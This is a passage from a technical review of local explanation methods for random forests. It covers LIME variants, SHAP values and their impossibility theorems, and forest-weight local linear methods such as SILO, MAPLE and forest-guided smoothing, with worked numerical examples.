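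In the same experiment, the linear surrogate's R² was below 0.5 for a fifth of the explanations of the original forest. Turning LIME's default binning back on raised the median R² to about 0.62, but with binning the surrogate is fitted to a different set of simplified inputs.

### Repairs and what they fix

The simplest way to fix a poor neighbourhood is to narrow the kernel. Laugel and colleagues moved the neighbourhood instead. Their method searches outward from the query until the predicted class changes, then samples around that point. Its average agreement with the model near each query was 0.97 on the half-moons, compared with 0.89 for default LIME and 0.96 for LIME with a tuned kernel. The gains were larger on four real data sets. On credit data, for example, the three scores were 0.85, 0.67 and 0.70. But the surrogate's slope now has a different meaning. In the one-split tree, the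 method would sample around 0, and with s = 0.5 the slope would be φ(0)/0.5 = 0.80. This shows which feature would flip the prediction, but not how the output responds to small changes at the query, where the tree's slope is still 0.

HF-LIME, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, proposed in December 2025, addresses both the neighbourhood and the straight line. It draws samples directly from a ball around the query, instead of sampling everywhere and reweighting. It then fits a surrogate made of hinge functions, each of which is zero on one side of a point and a straight line on the other. Two hinges can imitate a step. In the one-split tree,

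5 × max(0, x + 0.1) − 5 × max(0, x − 0.1)

is 0 below −0.1, rises to 1 at 0.1 and stays there, so it shows both the flat stretch around the query and the drop. HF-LIME then combines the coefficients of each feature's hinges into one score. Adding 5 and −5 would give 0, which is the correct slope at the query but hides the drop again.

Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate. The table gives the typical gap (root mean squared error) between surrogate and model for forests of 200 trees at LIME's default width.

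| Data set | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.376 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| Diabetes | 0.247 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Breast cancer | 0.367 | 0.065 | 0.040 |
| Credit | 0.320 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| Liver | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

Across all the models and widths tested, HF-LIME's error was 65% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. For these forests, about four-fifths of the improvement over LIME came from the sampling, which LEMON shares, and the rest came from the hinges. The test inputs came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME train on, which gives both an advantage over LIME. Sampling from this ball also ignores correlations between features, so HF-LIME still produces unrealistic inputs.

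*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, March 2026) introduces NDT-LIME, which replaces only LIME's linear surrogate. The method fits an ordinary decision tree to LIME's samples, softens its splits into gradual transitions, and then adjusts them to match the model more closely. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested it on neural networks, not forests. On California house prices, the surrogate's R² was 0.30 for a linear model, 0.89 for an ordinary tree and 0.96 for the softened one, so most of the gain came from switching to a tree. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the linear surrogate did better, with 0.87 against 0.71. The softened trees were also less stable from run to run on some data sets. On images of digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations fell from 0.98 to 0.82. A tree surrogate predicts in steps, as a forest does, but a tree small enough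 to read can't reproduce the steps of several hundred others.

Other variants, listed by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, target the remaining failures. DLIME removes sampling noise by using clusters of data instead of random draws, OptiLIME searches for a kernel width that balances fit against stability, and MeLIME samples from neighbourhoods that follow the data. Burger avoids unrealistic inputs more simply, by resampling nearby real records, and this produced no impossible values in the census data. The method requires access to suitable data and a definition of "nearby", which a forest's own weights could provide.

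## What do SHAP values measure, and where do they mislead?

Unlike LIME, whose coefficients depend on the neighbourhood it samples, SHAP compares the prediction with an average prediction, called the baseline, and divides the difference among the features. Each feature's share is its SHAP value. The division follows a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among its players. Software can compute SHAP values for a forest quickly and often exactly, so interpreting them is usually harder than computing them.

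### Sharing out the difference

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates the rule with a tree that scores disease risk. It predicts 80 for a patient with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for anyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20, and the prediction for a patient with both symptoms is 60 points above average. If we learn about the fever first, the expected prediction rises from 20 to 40, and the cough then adds 40. If we learn about the cough first, the cough adds 20 and the fever adds 40. Averaging over the two orders gives each symptom 30 points.

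With M features, let v(S) be the expected prediction when we know only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = the sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)!/M!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

The fraction is the share of all orders in which the features in S come before i and the others come after it. In any one order, the changes lead from the baseline to the prediction, so the scores always satisfy

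φ₁ + … + φ_M = prediction − baseline.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and argued for it partly on the grounds that only SHAP values are additive scores with three properties. The first is local accuracy, which means that the scores and a baseline sum to the model's prediction. The second is that a missing feature scores zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its score can't fall.

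Saabas's older method for trees lacks consistency because it considers features only in the order the tree splits on them. If the risk tree splits on fever first, this method gives fever a score of 20 and cough a score of 40. A second tree adds 10 points for anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. Cough matters more in this tree, but its Saabas score drops from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

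Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 points. An equal split was the most common answer. This shows that Shapley values match people's intuitions, but not that they are faithful.

### Leaving a feature out

The formula needs a definition of v(S), but a forest can't predict with some of its features missing. There are two common definitions. The interventional one keeps the known features at the query's values, fills in the others from a background sample, and averages the outputs. The conditional one averages the outputs only over cases whose known features match the query's.

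Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model that outputs x₁ and ignores a second feature, x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the query (1, 1), the expected predictions are:

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
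| x₂ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The conditional scores are 0.25 each, because learning x₂ reveals x₁. Both pairs sum to the prediction minus the baseline, so we can't use the sum to determine which definition is right.

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional scores. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the world, so measuring an input's effect means setting that input and leaving the others alone. Conditional scores can also hide differences between models. A second model that outputs the average of x₁ and x₂ gets 0.25 and 0.25 under both definitions, so the conditional scores are the same for a model that uses both features and one that ignores x₂.

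Conditional scores are also hard to estimate. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that they are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose every training example has a unique value for each feature, as might happen with incomes recorded to the penny, and the query is one of those examples. If we condition on exact matches in the training data, any single feature value identifies the query, so v(S) equals the query's prediction for every set S except the empty one. Every feature then gets the same score, even one that the forest never uses.

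Interventional scores have a different weakness, which LIME shares. They can depend on off-distribution inputs. Calculating v(S) for x₁ alone requires the model's output at (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. A developer can manipulate the explanations by changing a model's outputs on such inputs without changing its predictions on real data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice between the definitions with the bank and the cancer laboratory. The interventional definition is better for finding out which features a particular forest used.

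### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with any model. It fits a linear surrogate whose inputs are 1 for each known feature and 0 for each unknown one, and whose target is v(S). Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat it as an instance of the same local-approximation framework they use for other explanation methods. Its distinctive part is the weight on a set of k known features,

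weight = (M − 1)/[(number of sets of size k) × k × (M − k)].

With ten features, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.1 to each set with one or nine known features, and about 0.0014 to each set with five. It gives the empty and full sets infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the baseline and the prediction exactly. LIME's weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features change.

The surrogate can still be wrong for feature sets between the empty set and the full set. In the conditional version of the two-feature case, knowing either feature alone raises the expected prediction by 0.5, but the two scores must sum to 0.5. The best fit gives each feature 0.25, which is its correct Shapley value, even though the surrogate then underestimates the expected prediction by 0.25 for each single-feature set.

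Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 30 have more than a billion, so KernelSHAP usually samples subsets and its scores vary from run to run. TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm for trees, avoids sampling by following all the subsets down each tree at once and recording what share of them reaches each leaf. Its running time grows with TLD² instead of TL2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree, D the maximum depth and M the number of features. They report that it explained a prediction from 1,000 boosted trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. In a random forest, a feature's score is the average of its scores in the individual trees.

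The calculation is exact for the v(S) it uses, but that v(S) may match neither of the two definitions above. In the original version, called path-dependent TreeSHAP, a split on a known feature sends the query down one branch. At a split on an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training examples. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that this estimates neither the interventional nor the conditional v(S), even with very large data sets. The paper also constructs two trees that have identical outputs but for which path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks the features differently.

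A small case shows how this can happen in a forest. Suppose there are ten training examples with two yes-or-no features, and the label equals x₁. Four examples have (0, 0), four have (1, 1), and there is one each of (0, 1) and (1, 0). Tree A splits on x₁ and stops. Tree B splits on x₂ first, perhaps because random feature selection offered nothing else at the root, and then on x₁. Both trees output x₁ for every input. For the query (1, 1), the scores are:

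| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.5 | 0 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.35 | 0.15 |

In tree B, x₂ = 1 leads to a branch where four of the five examples have x₁ = 1, so knowing x₂ raises v(S) from 0.5 to 0.8. In tree A, knowing x₂ does not change v(S). The path-dependent scores therefore match the interventional scores for tree A and the conditional scores for tree B. A forest with equal numbers of both trees would get 0.425 for x₁ and 0.075 for x₂, which match neither the interventional nor the conditional scores.

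Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that such errors can persist however much data the algorithm has. They recommend interventional scores, which another version of TreeSHAP calculates from a background sample. Its running time rises with the size of that sample, and they note that the standard software uses at most 100 background examples. In a tree that outputs 0 for half the population and 1 for the other half, a random background of 100 gives a baseline with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a score of 0.5 would often come out anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55. Their algorithm, FastPD, makes larger backgrounds practical for moderately deep trees, because its running time grows with the number of explained predictions plus the number of background examples, not with their product.

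### Why a score is not a slope

Even a perfectly calculated interventional score may not answer the reader's question. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score of a feature as

φᵢ = slope × (the query's value − the average value).

For the model f(x) = x, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, the SHAP value at x = 0 is 0, although the slope is 1 everywhere. At x = −0.5 the SHAP value is −0.5, although raising x would raise the output.

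The one-split tree has the opposite problem. With the four training inputs as background, the baseline is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The tree outputs 1 for the query of 0.5, so the query's score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though a small change to the query doesn't change the output. Inputs of 0.01 and 50 also get a score of 0.5, though the first is very close to the point where the output drops and the second is far from it. The score therefore fails the input-change test if we read it as a slope. It does equal the average drop in output when we replace the query's value with one drawn at random from the background.

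Defenders of SHAP reply that it was built to answer this question. Janzing and colleagues make this point in response to another objection. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. The first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 10%. When both are 2, their scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model uses them in the same way. Sundararajan and Najmi say this violates symmetry. Janzing and colleagues answer that the value further from its average explains more of why the output is unusual, and that a value equal to its average explains none. By the same reasoning, a score of 0 at x = 0 is correct.

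This contrast with the average can be useful. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes boosted trees that predict how long surgery will take. Partway through the post-training data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap wasn't visible in the model's overall error, but when they applied SHAP to the error, the scores for one of the rooms showed clearly when the swap began. SHAP suited this task because the researchers wanted to know which feature accounted for a departure from the usual error.

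However, the score depends on the background. In the one-split tree, a background of only 1 and 2 gives the query a score of 0, and a background of only −2 and −1 gives it a score of 1. All three scores are correct for their respective comparisons. A bank that compares a refused applicant with all past applicants may give different reasons for the refusal than a bank that compares the applicant only with approved ones, so an explanation should include the background used.

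SHAP values can also hide interactions between features. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the average prediction is 5. Fixing the first feature at the query's value changes this to 10, fixing the second changes it to 3, and fixing both gives 12. The second feature therefore lowers the expected prediction by 2 if we add it first and raises it by 2 if we add it last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0. The first feature gets 7, and a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the second had no effect. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting the separate effects (5 for the first feature, −2 for the second and 4 for their interaction) instead of merging them. Lundberg and colleagues offer SHAP interaction values for the same purpose. *Explainable AI for Trees* used them on a model of mortality, where a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more at younger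 ages.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2024, cited in Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026, *The Attribution Impossibility*) showed that SHAP can misrank the features of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They judge a feature's relevance by whether it belongs to any minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. Suppose a tree outputs 0 if x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and 1 otherwise, and all four input combinations are equally common. At (1, 1), x₁ = 1 is enough to guarantee an output of 1. x₂ belongs to no minimal set, but its Shapley value is −0.125, compared with 0.375 for x₁.

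The negative score is calculated correctly. Before we know x₁, learning that x₂ = 1 lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. But the score would mislead someone who asks which facts about this case determine the output, because x₂ makes no difference once x₁ is 1.

### Opposite behaviour with the same score

People read SHAP scores as information about what would happen if a feature changed, although a defender could accept all these cases and reply that the scores should not be read as slopes. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' relative risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to motivate a proof that such inferences have no general guarantee of being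 correct.

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers any method with two properties. First, its scores must sum to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. Second, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they describe the theorem as showing that no method can have both. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but leave the proof to future work.

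The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around the query and that some of the background lies outside the neighbourhood of interest. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with suitable straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. The scores do reveal the slopes of linear models, which don't meet it.

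Under these conditions, for any two behaviours near the query, there are models that behave in those two ways and have the same score. Suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether the output rises or falls near the query. Any rule the user adopts must treat a rising model and a falling one alike if their scores are equal. Bilodeau and colleagues measure a rule by its worst case on each side:

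- Specificity is the lowest probability of saying "rises" for any model that rises.
- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of saying "falls" for any model that falls.

They prove that the two can't sum to more than one. Tossing a coin without looking at the model achieves 0.5 for each, which already reaches that limit. This is what "no better than random guessing" means in the theorem. The theorem is about what a user can guarantee across all models in the class, not how often SHAP points the wrong way for a typical one.

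They also have an average-case result for a much simpler family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, if the background average of xⁿ is between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope differ in sign for 25% to 50% of the models. In their experiments on neural networks, SHAP was also close to guessing on most tasks.

The theorem requires continuous models made of straight-line pieces. A forest's output moves in steps, so the theorem as written doesn't cover forests, but the same argument works with steps. The trees below all output 0 for negative inputs, and the background is still −2, −1, 1 and 2.

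| Tree | Output from 0 to 0.6 | Output from 0.6 to 0.8 | Output above 0.8 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat nearby | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rises nearby | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Falls nearby | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flat nearby, higher far away | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.5 |

The first three trees respond differently to a small increase but have the same score. The last tree responds exactly as the first does within 0.3 of the query, but its score has the opposite sign because its output is higher at distant background inputs. If some of the background fell between 0.6 and 0.8, we could make the scores equal again by changing the value of a distant leaf. With more features, a forest can consist of trees that each split on only one feature, and each feature's score then depends only on the trees that split on it.

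So a SHAP score alone can't guarantee anything about how a forest responds near the query. Knowing the training data may still help, because it can make some of these trees much less plausible than others. The theorem excludes this knowledge by design.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly instead. To find out whether the output is sensitive to a feature, a user can try many values of that feature and see whether the output changes. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect whether a 5% change in the features changes the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The calculation assumes a limit on how steep the model can be, but a forest has no such limit because its output jumps at each split.

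A forest also makes the task easier because, when only one feature changes, the output can change only at that feature's split points. These points divide the feature's range into intervals, and one query in each interval gives the complete answer. If 500 trees each have 20 splits on income, at most 10,001 queries will trace the prediction over every possible income, with the applicant's other features held fixed. For the one-split tree, two are enough. The result is a curve rather than a single score, but it shows both the flat stretch and the drop. But varying two such features together could require about 100 million queries. Some of the queries may also be off-distribution, such as a very high income combined with a history of unpaid bills.

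### Rankings that change with the seed

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem is about retraining. They show that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They define the terms as follows:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model in the set under consideration.
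- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, without ties. (Bilodeau and colleagues use the same word for scores that sum to the prediction minus the baseline.)

For the proof, suppose that one model relies more on income and another, trained on the same data with a different seed, relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other. If the ranking is also stable, it orders them the same way for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of the models.

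The theorem therefore concerns a set of models. For a single forest, sorting the features by importance still gives a ranking that is faithful and, barring ties, complete. The theorem also concerns each feature's importance to the model as a whole, such as its average absolute SHAP value over many predictions, rather than its score in one prediction. It applies to any importance measure that ranks the features differently across good models. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help if the two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

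Correlation alone doesn't produce such disagreement. In simulations with correlations up to 0.7, Caraker and colleagues found that a difference of about 15% between two features' effects was enough to stabilize their order. Their results conflict at a correlation of 0.9. When the effects differed by 0.2, the order flipped in 48% of comparisons in one table and in none in another.

Forests have an advantage here over boosted trees. In boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, so an early choice between two similar features can affect the whole model. A forest's trees grow independently, so these choices tend to even out. Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the ratio between the importances of two interchangeable features approaches 1 as the number of trees, T, grows, with a gap of order 1/√T. The two features can still swap ranks with each new seed, since any difference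 in importance decides the order, but in a large forest that difference is very small.

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains several models with different seeds (they recommend at least 25), averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across them, and reports a tie if the difference between two features' averages is too small to be reliable. This is a sensible way to describe what a training procedure tends to learn from the data, but it is less suitable for explaining a decision already made with one forest. They give the example of a lender whose stated reason for a refusal switches between income and debt ratio when it retrains the model, and compare the reason to a coin flip. But the two models may rely on different features, in which case each reason is faithful to its own model. An average over 25 other forests could report a tie between income and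 debt ratio even if the forest used to refuse the loan relied mainly on income.

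## Can forest weights also explain which features matter?

A forest's weights rank training examples, but an analyst can also use them to fit a linear model around the query and read its slopes as feature scores. These scores look like LIME's, but LIME fits its linear model to the forest's predictions, whereas most of the forest-based methods fit theirs to recorded outcomes. Their slopes may therefore describe the data better than they describe the forest.

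### Fitting a line to the forest's neighbours

A forest's prediction is the single number that best fits the training labels when each example's squared error counts in proportion to its smoother weight. Replacing the single number with a line means choosing a and b to minimise

the sum, over the training examples, of wᵢ(x) × [yᵢ − a − b × (xᵢ − x)]².

Here a is the new prediction at the query x, and b is the slope. With several features, there is one slope for each.

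Suppose the six-label example has one feature, whose values for A, B, C and D are -2, -1, 0 and 1 relative to the query. Their weights are 1/9, 5/18, 4/9 and 1/6, and their labels are 10, 12, 20 and 22. The fitted line rises by 4.86 for each unit of the feature and predicts 18.6 at the query, compared with the forest's 17. The forest's prediction is lower because the weighted average of its neighbours' feature values is a third of a unit below the query, and the line corrects for that.

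Bloniarz, Talwalkar and colleagues (2016), in *Supervised Neighborhoods for Distributed Nonparametric Regression*, designed this method, called SILO, to improve predictions, especially when the data are spread over many machines. They call the neighbourhoods "supervised" because the labels help to shape them. Bloniarz (2016), in *Leveraging latent structure in high-dimensional data*, illustrates this with a function that varies along only one of its two features. The forest's weights fall off quickly along that feature and spread widely along the other. In a simulation with 500 redrawn sets of noise, adding the line reduced the forest's bias and slightly increased its variance.

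SILO's prediction is still a weighted sum of training labels, but its weights differ from the forest's and can be negative. For a query at 0.5, the one-split tree gives the labels at 1 and 2 a weight of 1/2 each. SILO fits a line through those two points, and the line's value at the query is 1.5 × (label at 1) − 0.5 × (label at 2). Both labels are 1, so SILO and the tree both predict 1, and SILO's slope is 0, which matches the tree's true slope there.

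The agreement depends on the labels being equal. If they were 0.8 and 1.2, the tree would still split at 0, predict 1 and be flat around the query. SILO would predict 0.6, with a slope of 0.4, because it fits a trend in the labels that the tree averages away. SILO also fails the label-change test as an explanation of the tree. Raising the label at 2 by one unit raises the tree's prediction by 0.5 but lowers SILO's by 0.5.

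Bloniarz proved that SILO's predictions approach the true average outcome as the amount of data grows, assuming among other things that the splits are chosen using separate data. If the forest's predictions also approach that average, the two sets of predictions will eventually agree. The proof does not cover SILO's slopes.

*Local Linear Forests* adds a ridge penalty, λb², which pulls the slopes towards zero. With labels of 0.8 and 1.2 and λ = 0.25, the slope falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8. With a very large penalty, the slope is close to zero and the prediction is close to the forest's own prediction of 1. The penalty therefore controls how far the method departs from an ordinary forest, but it is set by cross-validation to predict outcomes well, not to match the forest.

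The method also changes how the trees grow. Before each split, it fits a ridge regression to the examples in the cell and then splits on the residuals. On a standard test function with five relevant features, ordinary trees split very often on the feature with the strongest linear effect, while the new trees rarely did. The final linear fit accounts for that effect instead. These changes matter for accuracy. *Local Linear Forests* reports that SILO reduced mean squared error on this function by only about 5%. With 500 training examples and 20 features, the new method's root mean squared error was 4.85, against 8.82 for an honest forest.

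All this work on local lines was meant to improve predictions. *Local Linear Forests* leaves the use of the slopes to future research.

### MAPLE's comparison with LIME

MAPLE (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018, *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations*) does use the slopes as explanations. It combines SILO's weights with DStump, an earlier method that uses the trees to select features. The weighted line uses only those features, which keeps the explanation short.

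MAPLE can make predictions itself or explain another model. To make predictions, it grows its forest on the training labels and fits its lines to them, so each line is the calculation that produces the corresponding prediction. To explain another model, it replaces the labels with that model's outputs, as LIME does. If that model is a forest, MAPLE grows a second forest to imitate it and takes the neighbourhoods from the second forest.

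A fully grown forest without bootstrapping reproduces the label of every training example with unique features, so fitting to its outputs at those examples is the same as fitting to their labels. With larger leaves or bootstrapping, the two fits differ.

Plumb and colleagues compared MAPLE with LIME using a version of the input-change test, which they call a causal metric. They changed the input, ran the model again, and measured how far the explanation's prediction was from the new output. MAPLE did better on seven of eight data sets from the UCI repository. This is good evidence that forest neighbourhoods can improve on LIME's default ones, which are often too wide to describe a model near the query.

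It is weaker evidence about the details of the method. One conference reviewer noted that the largest data set had only 2,214 examples, and asked for a comparison with SILO on the same metric to show whether selecting features had helped. According to the reviewer, Plumb and colleagues replied that SILO's explanations would have been more complex because they use many more features. The reviewer kept the recommendation at a marginal accept.

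Forest neighbourhoods tend to stop where the output jumps, so the line can miss the jump. In the one-split tree, the line has a slope of zero and doesn't show the drop at 0. MAPLE addresses this by looking at which training examples have weight. As the query falls past 0, the weight moves all at once from the examples at 1 and 2 to those at −2 and −1. A feature that causes such a shift matters to the model even if its slope is zero. The reviewer pointed out that the paper demonstrated this only on simulated data.

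### Forest-guided smoothing

In *Forest Guided Smoothing*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) instead replace the forest's weights with a smooth bell-shaped function of about the same width, and use that to fit the line. The result is easier to analyse than a forest, and a user can widen or narrow the neighbourhood with a single setting.

Their method starts by dividing the data in two. The first half grows an ordinary forest. For each query, the forest's weights on the first half then determine a bandwidth matrix,

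H = the square root of the sum of wᵢ(x) × (xᵢ − x)(xᵢ − x)ᵀ,

where xᵢ − x is the list of differences between example i and the query, one for each feature. With one feature, H is just the typical distance from the query to its neighbours (the root of the weighted mean squared distance). With several features, the matrix also records whether neighbours that are far away in one feature tend to be far away in another.

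The method then centres a symmetric kernel on the query, with a width of h × H. The default is h = 1, which matches the spread of the forest's weights, and h = 2 doubles it. With one feature and a Gaussian kernel, example i gets the weight

exp(−(xᵢ − x)²/(2h²H²)).

Finally, weighted least squares fits a line to the labels in the second half of the data. The line's value at the query is the new prediction, and its slopes are the feature scores. Since the second half's labels don't affect the bandwidth, the prediction is a linear smoother of those labels once the forest is fixed.

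The paper's formula has an extra factor of 1/n inside the square root, where n is the number of examples. This appears to be a mistake. The forest's weights already sum to one, so the weighted sum is an average, and dividing it by n would make the kernel √n times too narrow, or about 22 times with 500 examples. In the paper's plots, the kernel is about as wide as the forest's weights, which fits the formula without 1/n.

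The one-split tree shows what the method does to a sharp step. To keep the example small, we use the same four training examples for both stages, a Gaussian kernel and no factor of 1/n. The query of 0.5 is 0.5 away from one neighbour and 1.5 from the other, and each has half the weight, so

H = √(0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 1.5²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

| Training input | Label | Forest weight | Kernel weight | Weight in the new prediction |
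|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The new prediction is 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, but the forest predicts 1. The new slope is 0.35, but the forest is flat at the query. Both of the forest's neighbours are to the right of the query, but the bandwidth depends only on their distance, so the symmetric kernel extends just as far to the left and crosses the split. As a result, almost a third of the weight in the new prediction goes to labels that the forest doesn't use.

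Changing h doesn't fix this. With h = 0.5 the prediction is 0.78 and the slope is 0.40, and with h = 2 they are 0.66 and 0.31. The prediction never exceeds 0.80, however narrow the kernel, because the nearest example alone can't determine a line and the next two are equally far away on opposite sides. With more training data near the query, a narrow kernel could stay on one side of the split, and the line would fit the flat stretch there.

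The slope also differs from the rate at which the new prediction changes. If the query moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the bandwidth shrinks and the method fits a new line, whose value at 0.6 is 0.725. The prediction rises by 0.044, whereas the slope at 0.5 would give a rise of 0.035.

So although this smoother starts from the forest's own weights, it is a surrogate that only approximates the forest, and its slopes depend on labels that may not have been used to train the forest. Suppose the second half of the data had the same inputs as the first, but labels of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The forest and the bandwidth would stay the same, but the slope would double to 0.70. If a forest had learned a false pattern from its half of the data, the slopes might well reflect the true pattern instead, and so misdescribe the forest.

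Verdinelli and Wasserman present the method as a tractable approximation to the forest, so the gap isn't a flaw in their reasoning. How much the gap matters depends on its size in realistic data.

### How close is the smoother to the forest?

Their main test is a simulation with 500 examples and five features, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Only the first two features affect the label:

Y = 10/(1 + e^(−10(X₁ − 0.5))) + 5/(1 + e^(−10(X₂ − 0.5))) + noise,

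where the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Verdinelli and Wasserman estimated the difference between the two predictors' mean squared errors as −0.134 ± 4.9 (a 95% interval) and concluded that the smoother appeared to be a good approximation to the forest.

The estimate doesn't support that conclusion because it compares each predictor with the outcomes, not with the other predictor. If one predictor were always 1 too high and the other always 1 too low, their mean squared errors would be equal, but their predictions would always differ by 2.

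The interval is also too wide to show that the two are equally accurate. *Local Linear Forests* reports results for the same function, noise level, number of features and number of examples. An honest forest's root mean squared error in predicting the true average outcome was 1.50, or 2.25 when squared. Even a perfect predictor would improve on that forest's squared error by only 2.25, which is less than the margin of ±4.9.

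Even the sign of the estimate is unclear. Verdinelli and Wasserman define the difference as the smoother's error minus the forest's, but their formula for estimating it reverses the order. An estimate of −0.134 would mean that the smoother was slightly more accurate than the forest under the definition, but slightly less accurate under the formula. They describe "a very slight loss in accuracy" for the smoother, which fits the formula.

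Their better evidence is a scatterplot of the smoother's predictions against the forest's, which compares the outputs directly. They also plot the two sets of residuals against each other and judge the fits very similar. In a one-dimensional example, they find that the smoother follows the forest's curve closely and the kernel matches the weights. These plots make it plausible that the approximation is good for smooth functions with few features. A correlation or an average gap between the two sets of predictions would have strengthened the case. The prediction and residual plots also don't test the slopes.

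Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest that they found little difference between the forest and the smoother partly because they hadn't tried complex, high-dimensional data. With many features, the bandwidth matrix has no inverse and the line needs a penalty, and they don't show how to handle either problem. They call it a challenging open problem to work out when a local smoother can approximate a complex predictor.

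### Slopes at several resolutions

Like the prediction, each slope is a weighted sum of labels. In the one-split example, the slope's weights on the labels at −2, −1, 1 and 2 are −0.09, −0.26, 0.13 and 0.22. This gives a simple standard error,

standard error of the slope = √(the sum of (slope weight)² × noise variance at that example),

which is 0.38 times the noise's standard deviation if the noise is the same everywhere. Verdinelli and Wasserman estimate the noise variance by growing a second forest on the first forest's squared residuals. This tends to underestimate the noise in some cases, so they multiply the estimated standard deviation by 1.5 by default.

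The standard error treats the forest as fixed, so it leaves out how much the bandwidth would change if the forest were grown again. It also ignores the bias from fitting a line to a curve, so Verdinelli and Wasserman call the resulting ranges variability intervals rather than confidence intervals. For predictions, they correct the bias by fitting the smoother at many values of h and extrapolating to a width of zero. At ten random points in the five-feature simulation, their nominal 90% intervals contained the true average outcome between 84% and 94% of the time, but they chose the range of h to give good coverage.

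Because a slope depends on the width of the neighbourhood, they recommend plotting it at several values of h. In the five-feature simulation, the slopes were uninformative at h = 0.1 and h = 0.5, but clearly singled out the first two features at h = 1 and h = 2. At the centre of the data, the intervals for those two features excluded zero once h was large enough, while the intervals for the third and fourth features included zero at every value of h.

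This handles the problem of choosing a neighbourhood more openly than LIME does, because readers can see how the slope changes with the choice. But the widths that worked here were at least as large as the forest's own neighbourhood, so the slopes describe trends over a fairly wide region. The simulation also checks the slopes against the function that generated the data. Agreement shows that the method found the features that matter in that function, but only suggests that the forest relied on them.

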